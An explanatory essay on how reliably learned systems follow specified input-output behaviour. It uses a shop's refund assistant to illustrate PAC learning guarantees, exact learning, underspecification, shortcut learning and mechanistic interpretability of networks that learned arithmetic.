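# How reliably learned systems follow specified input-output behaviour

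## What does it mean for a learned system to follow a specification?

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Its developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that turn an input into an output. Chatbots, spam filters, speech transcription and tools that look for tumours in scans all work this way. A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. In ordinary software, one unacceptable output counts as a defect, however rare it is. Whether learned systems can be held to the same standard matters more now that companies let them answer customers, write software and pay out money.

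Suppose an online shop's assistant reads customers' messages and either issues a refund or declines. The shop's rule is that the assistant must refund an unopened item returned within 30 days of purchase, including day 30, and decline every other request. If a customer returns sealed headphones on day 30, issuing a refund is right, and declining because the 30 days are over is wrong. But the rule does not settle what to do with a sealed parcel posted on day 29 that reaches the warehouse on day 32, because "returned" could mean posted or received. Until the shop chooses one meaning, nobody can mark either decision right or wrong.

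### A programmed function and a trained one

A programmer could write the shop's decision in one line:

`refund = unopened and days_since_purchase <= 30`

If the two facts on the right-hand side are correct, the computer makes the right decision every time, and anyone who reads the line can see what happens on day 30 without running it. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building software with learned parts, illustrates the usual standard with a function that returns the date after a given date. Nobody would consider it good enough for such a function to be right for 99 percent of dates. Developers may leave a known error in place because fixing it costs too much, but they still call it a bug.

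Customers, however, write in their own words rather than sending two facts. One might write that the headphones came on the 3rd, that the box is dented but the seal is on, and that a sister might have wanted them. No programmer can list every way of wording this. Kästner contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, whose description can point to the tax code, with one that transcribes speech, whose description gives little more than its purpose. In his account, developers turn to machine learning because they cannot write down the mapping from input to output. The refund assistant lies somewhere between these cases. Its reading of the message is inexact, but the decision itself is exact, so many of its outputs are still plainly right or wrong.

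The model, the part that learns, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A training example pairs an input with the wanted output, here a customer's message with "refund" or "decline". The loss measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one. If the right answer is "refund" and the model gives it probability q, a common loss is −ln q, which is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and about 2.3 when q is 0.1. Training changes the numbers in small steps that lower the average loss over the examples. The procedure uses only outputs for particular messages, so no step compares the model's rule with the shop's rule. Learned behaviour can therefore be wrong even when the developers implemented the learning algorithm correctly, as *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out, and there may be no faulty line of code to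 repair.

The training distribution is the mix of inputs from which the developers drew their examples. A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise those examples and still fail on new inputs. To detect this, developers run a held-out test, in which they keep some examples out of training and use them to estimate the error rate. Kästner explains that developers who compare many versions of a model on the same held-out examples end up fitting the model to those examples, so they also set aside a final batch and, ideally, use it only once. Even then, the estimate holds only for inputs from the same mix.

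### Language models and agents

Most current assistants of this kind use a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A shop can put its refund rule in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, without new training.

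The sampling temperature, T, controls how random the choice of token is. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose the only options are "refund" and "decline", and "refund" scores 2 points higher. The assistant then refunds about 88 percent of the time at T = 1, 98 percent at T = 0.5, and 73 percent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable but not necessarily correct. If "decline" wrongly scores higher on day 30, lowering the temperature makes that mistake more likely.

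Developers usually train such a model in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, on enormous amounts of text and other data, followed by stages that refine the result. One of the later methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes it as discovery by trial and error. For the refund assistant, a developer might score each decision 1 if it matches the shop's rule and 0 if it does not, then adjust the model to make high-scoring decisions more probable. The scores then serve as a substitute for the specification during training.

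Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the model from the system, which includes the model and the surrounding software, such as a chat window, filters and a connection to the order database. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and with little human oversight. A refund agent would look up the order, work out the date and send the payment itself. Its specification has to cover its actions as well as its final message, because an agent that makes the right decision but pays twice has still failed.

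### A formula, a rule in words, a set of examples

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify a solution. The two can coincide, as in their example of the equation x³ − x = 0, which sets the task and lets anyone check a proposed answer by substitution. They class this task as free of ambiguity, which is nearly true. Substitution confirms that 1 is a solution, but it does not show that an answer of 1 alone omits 0 and −1.

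The shop's formula doesn't specify how its terms apply to real cases. Someone must decide what counts as unopened and which date to use in the calculation. A programmer who uses the date of arrival has decided the case of the late parcel, perhaps without noticing.

A rule in words is easier to write and covers cases that nobody listed beforehand, but it can be ambiguous. Stoica and colleagues note that people deal with ambiguity through shared context and by asking questions. In their example, a user who wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, asks an assistant how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, and gets the flight time from Italy to France. The assistant could have asked which cities the user meant, or stated its assumptions in the answer. According to *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), engineers want a requirement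 to be complete, consistent, correct, unambiguous and testable. The shop's sentence is already ambiguous. AI developers nonetheless rely on rules in words to specify how whole models should behave. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) describe publishing model "specifications" or "constitutions" as an emerging best practice. They add that the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is hard to draw when the same information has harmless and harmful uses.

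Writing a rule down does not ensure that a system's outputs follow it. Stoica and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund. The airline eventually had to honour the policy its chatbot had made up. They propose specifying the policies and checking answers against them.

Specifying a rule by examples leaves the most behaviour undefined. Suppose the shop supplies five past decisions on sealed items: refunds on days 5, 12 and 29, and refusals on days 45 and 60. Sixteen cut-offs fit these decisions, from day 29 to day 44, and only one is the shop's rule. Adding a refund on day 30 and a refusal on day 31 rules out the other fifteen. But if the refunded items all happened to be cheap, the examples still don't rule out other kinds of rule, such as one that depends on price.

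Engineers still treat examples as a specification of sorts. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) regards training data as detailed requirements for the intended behaviour, and Kästner calls input-output pairs partial or implicit specifications. He also suggests that one can view the trained model itself as a specification derived from data. That view helps explain why machine learning resembles finding out what customers need, but it is no use for judging compliance, because a model that is its own specification can never violate it. The shop needs a standard separate from the model to say that the assistant wrongly refused a customer.

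### Capability and reliability

Capability means that a system can produce a correct output at least sometimes. Reliability means that it does so consistently, across repeated runs and across the inputs that the specification covers. Suppose a system handles a particular request correctly 90 percent of the time, independently on each run. Over ten runs it will almost certainly succeed at least once, so it has the capability, but the chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

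Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate can hide differences that matter to users. Suppose a tenth of the requests to a shop's AI assistant come from customers who lost their receipt. An assistant that fails on exactly those requests and one that fails on a random tenth both score 90 percent, but the shop can route only the first assistant's hard cases to a clerk, because it can't tell in advance which requests the second will fail. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They treat all four as independent of raw capability, so a modest system can be very reliable within a narrow range of work.

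A claim that a learned system is reliable has to include the range of conditions it covers. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, starts from ISO 8402, an engineering standard that ties reliability to a required function, stated conditions and a stated period. "The assistant is reliable" is vague until someone specifies the requests, languages and period it covers.

Correctness across inputs can also be judged in two ways. One is the error rate, which is the probability that a request drawn at random from the usual mix gets an unacceptable output. The other is correctness on every input, a stricter standard that requires an acceptable output for every request the specification covers. Learning theory's best-known guarantees concern the error rate. Learning to meet the stricter standard is called exact learning. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 requests concern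 sealed items returned on day 30, and the assistant stops refunding after day 29 but is otherwise perfect. Its accuracy is 99.5 percent, but it refuses all 50 of those customers. A held-out test of 200 requests would contain, on average, one such request.

*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector could have an average accuracy of 99.99 percent and still consistently fail to detect wheelchair users. The chapter warns against treating a model's mistakes as random, like the fracture of a steel axle, because they often cluster around particular kinds of input.

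Kästner concludes that developers should ask whether a model fits its purpose rather than whether it is correct. An accuracy of 99 percent may be exceptional for a cancer prognosis and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10 percent may be enough in drug discovery if chemists are willing to sift through the results. This advice suits tasks for which nobody can write down the rule, but it suits the refund desk less well, because a customer on day 30 is entitled to a refund whatever the model's average accuracy.

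### Three sources of failure

When the shop regrets something the assistant did, the specification may have left something out. The shop's rule does not require the item to have been bought there. Someone who returns sealed headphones bought from a competitor last week meets every condition, so an assistant that gives a refund has followed the rule. Casper and colleagues treat the omission of important constraints as a basic difficulty in stating what a system is for. In engineering terms, the refund passes verification, which compares a system with its specification, but fails validation, which compares both with what people need.

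Alternatively, the specification is sound but the system learned a different rule. The assistant may refund up to day 29, or refund whenever a message contains the word "sealed". It can apply such a rule every time, and its decisions will still match the shop's on most requests.

The remaining possibility is that the system applies the right rule inconsistently. The assistant might refund a day-30 return but decline an identical message the next day because its outputs are sampled randomly, or it might handle short messages correctly but miss the purchase date in a long one.

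The shop can often tell these apart by sending the same message many times and then changing one fact at a time. Refusals on every run at day 30 and never at day 29 point to a wrong cut-off. Refusals on only some runs of an identical message point to inconsistency. If the outputs match the rule and the manager still objects, the rule needs rewriting, and further training on it won't help. The diagnosis is harder when the wording changes. If an assistant refunds a customer who writes "the seal is intact" but declines one who writes "I never opened it", it may have learned a rule about phrases, or it may have learned the right rule and apply it inconsistently. Its outputs alone are often consistent with both explanations.

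## What does success on training examples guarantee?

An assistant that decides every training example correctly may still have the wrong rule. The shop's five past decisions fitted sixteen different cut-offs. Learning theory can still guarantee a low error rate from surprisingly few examples. Learning the exact rule is harder, and random examples are a poor way to do it.

### A guarantee about the average

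In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and asked which rules a computer could learn in a realistic number of steps. The theory of "probably approximately correct" learning grew out of that paper. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a short proof of the theory's simplest guarantee.

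Let H be the set of rules that the training procedure can choose from, and |H| the number of rules in it. Suppose that H is finite and contains the right rule, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the procedure returns some rule that fits them all. Choose a tolerable error rate, ε, and count a rule as bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gives the right output on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ, an acceptable chance of an unlucky sample, gives

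m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the returned rule has an error rate of at most ε.

If H contains every rule that fits in 100 bits, then |H| is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and ln|H| is 69.3. With δ at 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and about 7,400 examples are enough for an error rate of 1 percent. Only the logarithm of |H| enters the formula, so doubling the number of rules adds just 69 examples. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand adds about 460. Lowering the error rate adds far more, and a rate of one in a million takes about 74 million examples.

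The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be far more than necessary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the set of all predictors that a C++ program of up to a billion bits could implement. For that set, the formula gives about 69 billion examples at 1 percent error. For large neural networks it is usually too pessimistic to be useful in practice, but it shows what kind of guarantee statistical learning provides.

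That guarantee limits only the average error rate across all cases. The assistant that wrongly refuses every day-30 return has an error rate of 0.5 percent, which a guarantee of 1 percent allows. A guarantee of 0.4 percent, which requires about 18,500 examples, would rule out this mistake but not one that affects a rarer group of customers.

Like a held-out test, the guarantee assumes that the distribution of requests doesn't change, although the shop doesn't need to know what that distribution is. If requests about sealed items returned on day 30 grow to a fifth of the total after a holiday sale, the same assistant's error rate rises from 0.5 to 20 percent.

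### Learning a rule exactly

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies exact identification, in which a learning method must stop and output a single rule that agrees with the target on every input. This criterion allows no errors and does not involve a distribution over inputs. To meet it, the method can make queries. A membership query returns the right answer for one input. An equivalence query proposes a whole rule and returns either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an input on which the proposed rule is wrong.

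Angluin illustrates membership and equivalence queries with poker. In a membership query, the learner presents two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the counterexample could be a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

Membership queries would identify the shop's cut-off among the sixteen possibilities in four questions. The developer asks the manager about a sealed item returned on day 37, then day 33, then day 31, and the manager answers "decline" each time. For day 30 the manager answers "refund", which leaves only one possible cut-off. Equivalence queries can be just as efficient. If the method may propose any rule, it can propose the majority vote of the remaining rules each time, so that each counterexample eliminates at least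 half of them. At most 100 such queries identify any one of 2¹⁰⁰ rules exactly, whereas 7,400 random examples secure only a 1 percent error rate.

The exact guarantee requires someone to find the counterexamples, however rare they are. Angluin doubts that a human expert can answer equivalence queries correctly and suggests testing the proposed rule on random examples instead. This is practical, but it makes the guarantee approximate again. Keeping a list of all the remaining rules is also infeasible for most problems.

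Even with a perfect teacher, learning a rule exactly can require far more data than learning it approximately. Suppose the unknown rule accepts exactly one string of n binary digits, and every rule the learner proposes must also accept exactly one. Angluin proves that a method using membership and equivalence queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is more than a million when n is 20. The number of random examples needed for an approximately correct answer grows only in proportion to n. If all strings are equally likely, even a wrong guess misclassifies only two of them, the string it accepts and the one it should have accepted.

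### Every input and every mix of inputs

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that developers who want reliable deductive reasoning should aim for exact learning. Developers of a general-purpose system don't know what mix of inputs it will receive, so they want it to do well on every mix rather than have a low error rate on just one.

Doing well on every mix of inputs is the same as doing well on every input, provided that the right answer to each input stays the same across mixes. The error rate on a mix is a weighted average of the error rates on individual inputs, so it can't exceed the error rate on the worst input, and a mix containing only that input reaches this maximum. For the assistant that stops refunding after day 29, the worst mix contains only sealed items returned on day 30, and its error rate there is 100 percent. Good results on a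 handful of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, don't guarantee success on every mix or on every input.

### What random examples miss

Even when every input has some chance of appearing, learning the exact rule from random examples can take roughly as many examples as there are possible inputs. György and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 shows this with two rules. The inputs are strings of d binary digits, all equally likely. One rule rejects every string, and the other accepts only the string of all zeros. Until the all-zero string appears, both rules give the same labels, so no learner can know which one produced them. Identifying the rule reliably therefore takes on the order of 2^d examples. A number roughly proportional to d² is enough to bring the average error below 1/d, both for these two rules and for all other linear classifiers, which add up weighted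 inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

Their Theorem 3.2 extends the argument to any set of rules and any distribution. The bound depends on p, the probability that the two rules in the set that disagree least often disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing when the correct rule is a particular one in the set.

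The proof uses the probability that n random examples all miss the inputs on which the two rules disagree. This probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np, so it is more than one half if n is below 1/(2p). When the examples all miss those inputs, the training data are identical under both rules, so the learner returns the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to more than one half, and at least one of them exceeds a quarter.

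The sample-size formula also gives an upper limit on the number of random examples needed for exact learning. If ε is smaller than p, every wrong rule in the set has an error rate above ε, so a rule that meets the guarantee must be the right one. About (1/p)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are therefore enough, which is practical when p is one in a hundred but not when it is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

György and colleagues consider a system that must report whether the first of two whole numbers is at least as large as the second. A competing rule reports whether the first is greater than the second. Both rules are linear classifiers, and both answer "yes" about half the time. They disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs for random 20-bit numbers (0 to 1,048,575). A training set of 100,000 random pairs has only about a 9 percent chance of containing an equal pair,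 and without one, the data fit both rules perfectly. A system that has learned the wrong rule is wrong on every equal pair, yet it has about a 91 percent chance of a perfect score on a held-out test of the same size.

The shop's rule has the same kind of boundary. "Within 30 days, including day 30" is a "less than or equal to" comparison, and an assistant that stops after day 29 has learned "less than". The shop is better off than in the 20-bit case only because day 30 is fairly common. If 50 requests in 10,000 arrive on day 30, a random sample of 1,000 misses them all less than 1 percent of the time. Samples are more likely to miss rarer combinations. A sealed item bought on 30 January of a leap year and returned on 29 February is also on day 30, so the customer is entitled to a refund. If purchases are spread evenly over the calendar, this describes about one request in 292,000, and a sample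 of 100,000 includes such a request only about 29 percent of the time.

Theorem 3.2 shows that every learner fails on some rule, but a learner that ignores its data and always returns "at least" will still succeed when that happens to be the target. György and colleagues rule out this kind of success for symmetric learners, which treat certain parts of a problem as interchangeable. With label symmetry, swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the training data swaps the predictions. With variable symmetry, reordering the input positions only reorders the learned rule in the same way.

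Exchanging the two numbers in the rule "the first number is at least the second", and then exchanging "yes" and "no", gives the rule "the first number is greater than the second". A learner that is symmetric under both exchanges has the same probability of failing on each rule, and since one probability is at least a quarter, both are. For 20-bit numbers, this holds for any training set of fewer than about 524,000 random pairs. The result applies to multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, when gradient descent (training in small steps that lower the loss) starts from a suitably random state. A similar result applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They don't treat positions as interchangeable, but they initially treat the symbols 0 and 1 alike, and exchanging those symbols also reverses the order of the numbers.

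The theorem assumes that the learner's only information is random labelled pairs, so it doesn't cover a language model trained on thousands of explanations of "at least" before it gets the first pair. György and colleagues accept that a learner with a suitable bias can escape the bound, but they argue that flexible learners lack such biases and that handling ordinary language requires a flexible learner.

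### Choosing the examples

A single equal pair, such as 7 and 7 with the answer "yes", is enough to distinguish "at least" from "greater than". Someone who knows the intended rule can choose such examples deliberately. A teaching set is a set of examples chosen so that a particular learner arrives at exactly that rule.

György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin linear classifier can learn any linear rule from a teaching set of at most 2d + 2 examples, where d is the number of components in each input. Such a classifier separates "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only those nearest examples determine the boundary, and a few of them are enough to fix it completely. Comparing two 20-bit numbers involves 40 binary digits, so 82 well-chosen examples can teach the classifier this task, which half a million random examples can't do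 reliably.

A teaching set made for one learner may not work for another. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to do very poorly when trained on those 82 examples, because its symmetries and flexibility let it fit them in many other ways. A more powerful learner needs a larger teaching set, and finding the smallest one may be infeasible. A language model also has to learn the language itself from data that nobody can choose example by example.

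*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many labelled examples are needed to single out one function from all those that a given type of network can compute. For circuits made of gates that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold, a modest number of examples is enough for some functions. But if the circuits may have just one more gate, every function that the smaller circuits could compute needs exponentially many. The extra gate can detect one pattern of input digits and force a wrong answer there. Each pattern gives a different faulty circuit that errs only on inputs with that pattern, so one example exposes at most one of them. If the pattern has t digits, at least 2ᵗ examples are necessary. A transformer with one additional attention head (a component that combines information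 from different positions) and slightly wider internal vectors has the same problem.

This result covers every possible network, but training might rarely produce the faulty ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums of 10-bit numbers. All of them made no errors on up to 20,000 training pairs and the same number of validation pairs, but ten still made mistakes on held-out pairs. No two of the ten shared a mistake, so exposing them all requires ten different pairs, and finding those by random sampling would take about three million samples.

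A system can learn more from examples of individual steps than from examples of final answers. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) trains networks on single steps of an algorithm, such as what to write and what to carry when two digits are both 1. It proves that 40 such examples are enough to learn to add two 10-bit numbers, although there are more than a million possible inputs. The result holds with high probability for the averaged output of many separately trained two-layer networks, in the limit of infinite width. It also requires an encoding that keeps the examples from interfering with one another, and longer numbers require retraining.

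In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) removed the limit on length by training small networks to read, write and move on an unlimited grid, imitating an expert program's visible actions. After training on 25 worked binary additions of numbers with at most three digits, several networks added 5,000-digit numbers without error, which can take 50 million correct actions in a row. Papazov and colleagues also extracted a finite table of rules from trained networks and proved that the table correctly adds numbers of any length. Their proof for the networks themselves depends on further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

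The examples alone did not guarantee this success. Papazov and colleagues also constructed a faulty controller that matches the expert on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Something in the training procedure favoured the better rule. The next section covers which rules networks learn in practice.

### Is exactness the right goal?

One objection that György and colleagues consider to their proposal is that present methods are working. Developers keep adding data wherever a model fails, and they may eventually assemble what is in effect a teaching set, or at least remove enough mistakes for practical purposes. György and colleagues reply that as people give these systems more freedom to act, even an improbable mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. This reply is weaker when less is at stake. A shop that wrongly refuses one customer in a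 million can apologise and compensate the customer, and it would be foolish to collect 74 million examples to avoid that. But the objection is also weakened by the fact that developers who had assembled a teaching set by accident would have no easy way of knowing it.

Another objection is that nobody can verify exactness. To check by brute force that a network correctly compares two 20-bit numbers, researchers would have to run it on about a trillion pairs. György and colleagues answer that achieving a goal and confirming it are different tasks, and that researchers can design systems that are easier to verify. Researchers have made some progress on a small scale. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), a formal verifier, which searches for violations of a specification, found failures in learned programs that had scored perfectly on sampled tests. Verification took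 so much computation that those checks covered only small sets of inputs.

Another criticism is that learning shouldn't produce the answers at all. In AlphaZero, which plays board games, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, learning guides a search while fixed rules determine what is valid. If the learned part is poor, the search is slower but the results remain valid. György and colleagues agree, but point out that the input must already be in symbolic form. If a learned translator turns ordinary language into symbols, the translator has to be flawless. They cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76 percent of mathematical statements into formal language on familiar kinds of input and 46 percent on unfamiliar ones.

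This division of labour is still a clear improvement for the refund desk. If the model only extracts whether the item is unopened and how many days have passed, one line of ordinary code can make the decision, and the model does not have to learn the day-30 cut-off. The assistant can still misread a message, but it can no longer apply the wrong cut-off to a message it has read correctly.

### The theorems and the state of current models

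György and colleagues also claimed in mid-2025 that even the most advanced systems regularly fail at easy deductive reasoning, and they blamed the statistical approach to training. Their theorems neither depend on that claim nor prove it, and no later model can overturn them. The theorems establish that random examples can't guarantee an exact rule, but not how often a particular model will go wrong.

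Some of the evidence behind the claim is old, including a 2024 result in which GPT-4 solved 0.6 percent of a set of travel-planning problems. Later results are mixed. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without tools in January 2026, and for multiplication told it to reply with only the number. The model multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. It also reported an odd number of 1s in the string 11000, which has two. Sato calls the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes its zero-error horizon. Two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 were both 98.6 percent accurate on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

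By November 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had written the proofs that Papazov and colleagues needed for their extracted rule tables, including inductive arguments that cover inputs of every length. The best models are therefore no longer generally poor at deduction. But writing a hard proof shows capability and doesn't establish that a model is reliable on easy problems such as 127 × 82. Sato found that a leading model still made isolated errors on very easy inputs at the start of 2026. New tests are needed to show whether newer models still make them.

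## Does the system learn the intended rule or another that fits the same examples?

When several rules fit the training examples, which one the system learns depends on factors outside the specification, such as the network's design, the training algorithm's settings and the random numbers used to start training. Researchers investigate which rule a model has learned by giving it unusual inputs and, in a few cases, by examining the network's internals to work out how it computes its answers.

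### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training usually begins by filling the network with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the seed. On held-out photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

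They then tested the copies on degraded versions of the photographs. With heavy pixelation, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its earlier value. The small differences on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do best on the degraded ones. The standard deviation depended on the kind of damage, and was just 0.3 points when only the brightness changed.

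D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different rules fit the training and test data equally well, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the system learns. A mismatch between clean training photographs and pixelated test ones does not by itself explain the failures, because it would make identically trained copies fail in the same way, and these failed to different degrees.

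The same thing happened with a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) is unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse model by chance, and could not tell which from the standard test.

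These experiments are from 2020, and image models have improved greatly since, but using a larger model and more training data did not remove the problem at the time. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier, pre-trained on a much bigger collection of images, whose copies scored 86.2 percent on ordinary photographs. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on those photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast versions.

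### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training distribution but is not the intended rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could succeed by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and all three rules would do equally well on a held-out test with similar pictures. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around.

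The simple network had a separate connection for every pixel, which made position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Its design would have excluded one of the rules that fitted the same examples.

Real data contain shortcuts that nobody put there deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Other classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Collecting far more data of the same kind does not necessarily help, because most of the new images of cows will also show them on grass.

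Some shortcuts even improve the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on held-out photographs. The shop would have this problem if its training messages included a clerk's note saying "looks fine to me". Choosing the assistant with the best held-out score would then favour one that relies on these notes, which new messages won't contain. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, a model that used shape would score as well on the original test as one that used position.

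### A network that learned a general procedure

Failures on unusual inputs show that a model has learned the wrong rule, but often don't show which rule it has learned. In small networks, researchers can sometimes work out the rule from the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 plus 7 is 4 on a 12-hour dial. They used a dial of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. They trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

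The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the other pairs, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa).
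2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine, to get the angle of the sum.
3. For each possible answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. Moving on by 113 numbers leads back to the same point, so the wrap-around needs no separate rule.
4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds the results.

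The last step is necessary because a single circle barely separates some answers. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the one off by 8 totals about 1.4.

To check the explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly.

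The trigonometric identity holds for every pair, including those outside the training set. The mechanism therefore gives a reason to expect right answers on untested pairs, which a good test score alone does not. This reason is not a proof, because the weights only approximate the formula. It also applies only to addition modulo 113, since the network cannot represent the number 113 or do ordinary addition.

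This result depended on weight decay as well as the examples. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, which works against solutions that need large ones. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok. The general procedure formed gradually before the test score jumped, and the jump came as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

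Later work found both variety and regularity in what such networks learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks trained with different settings had learned qualitatively different mechanisms. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack Davis about AI risk, explains a mechanism that averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints between 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 11 and 7 all lie on the line from 3 to 9, and each pair adds up to 6 modulo 12. Two networks can thus compute the same rule in different ways, and the difference is harmless to someone who only needs the right output.

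*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had found a disordered mix of frequencies and no clear procedure, because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Using one suited to multiplication, the paper finds that the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore look disorderly simply because researchers have analysed it with the wrong tool.

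### A language model that combines partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of them, mainly the small model Llama3-8B, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity recorded on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

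Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a particular last digit, to a remainder after division, or to two equal numbers. A few such patterns can be enough to identify one answer. For example, the numbers from 150 to 180 that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The right answer usually gets the highest total score, so no single neuron has to do the subtraction.

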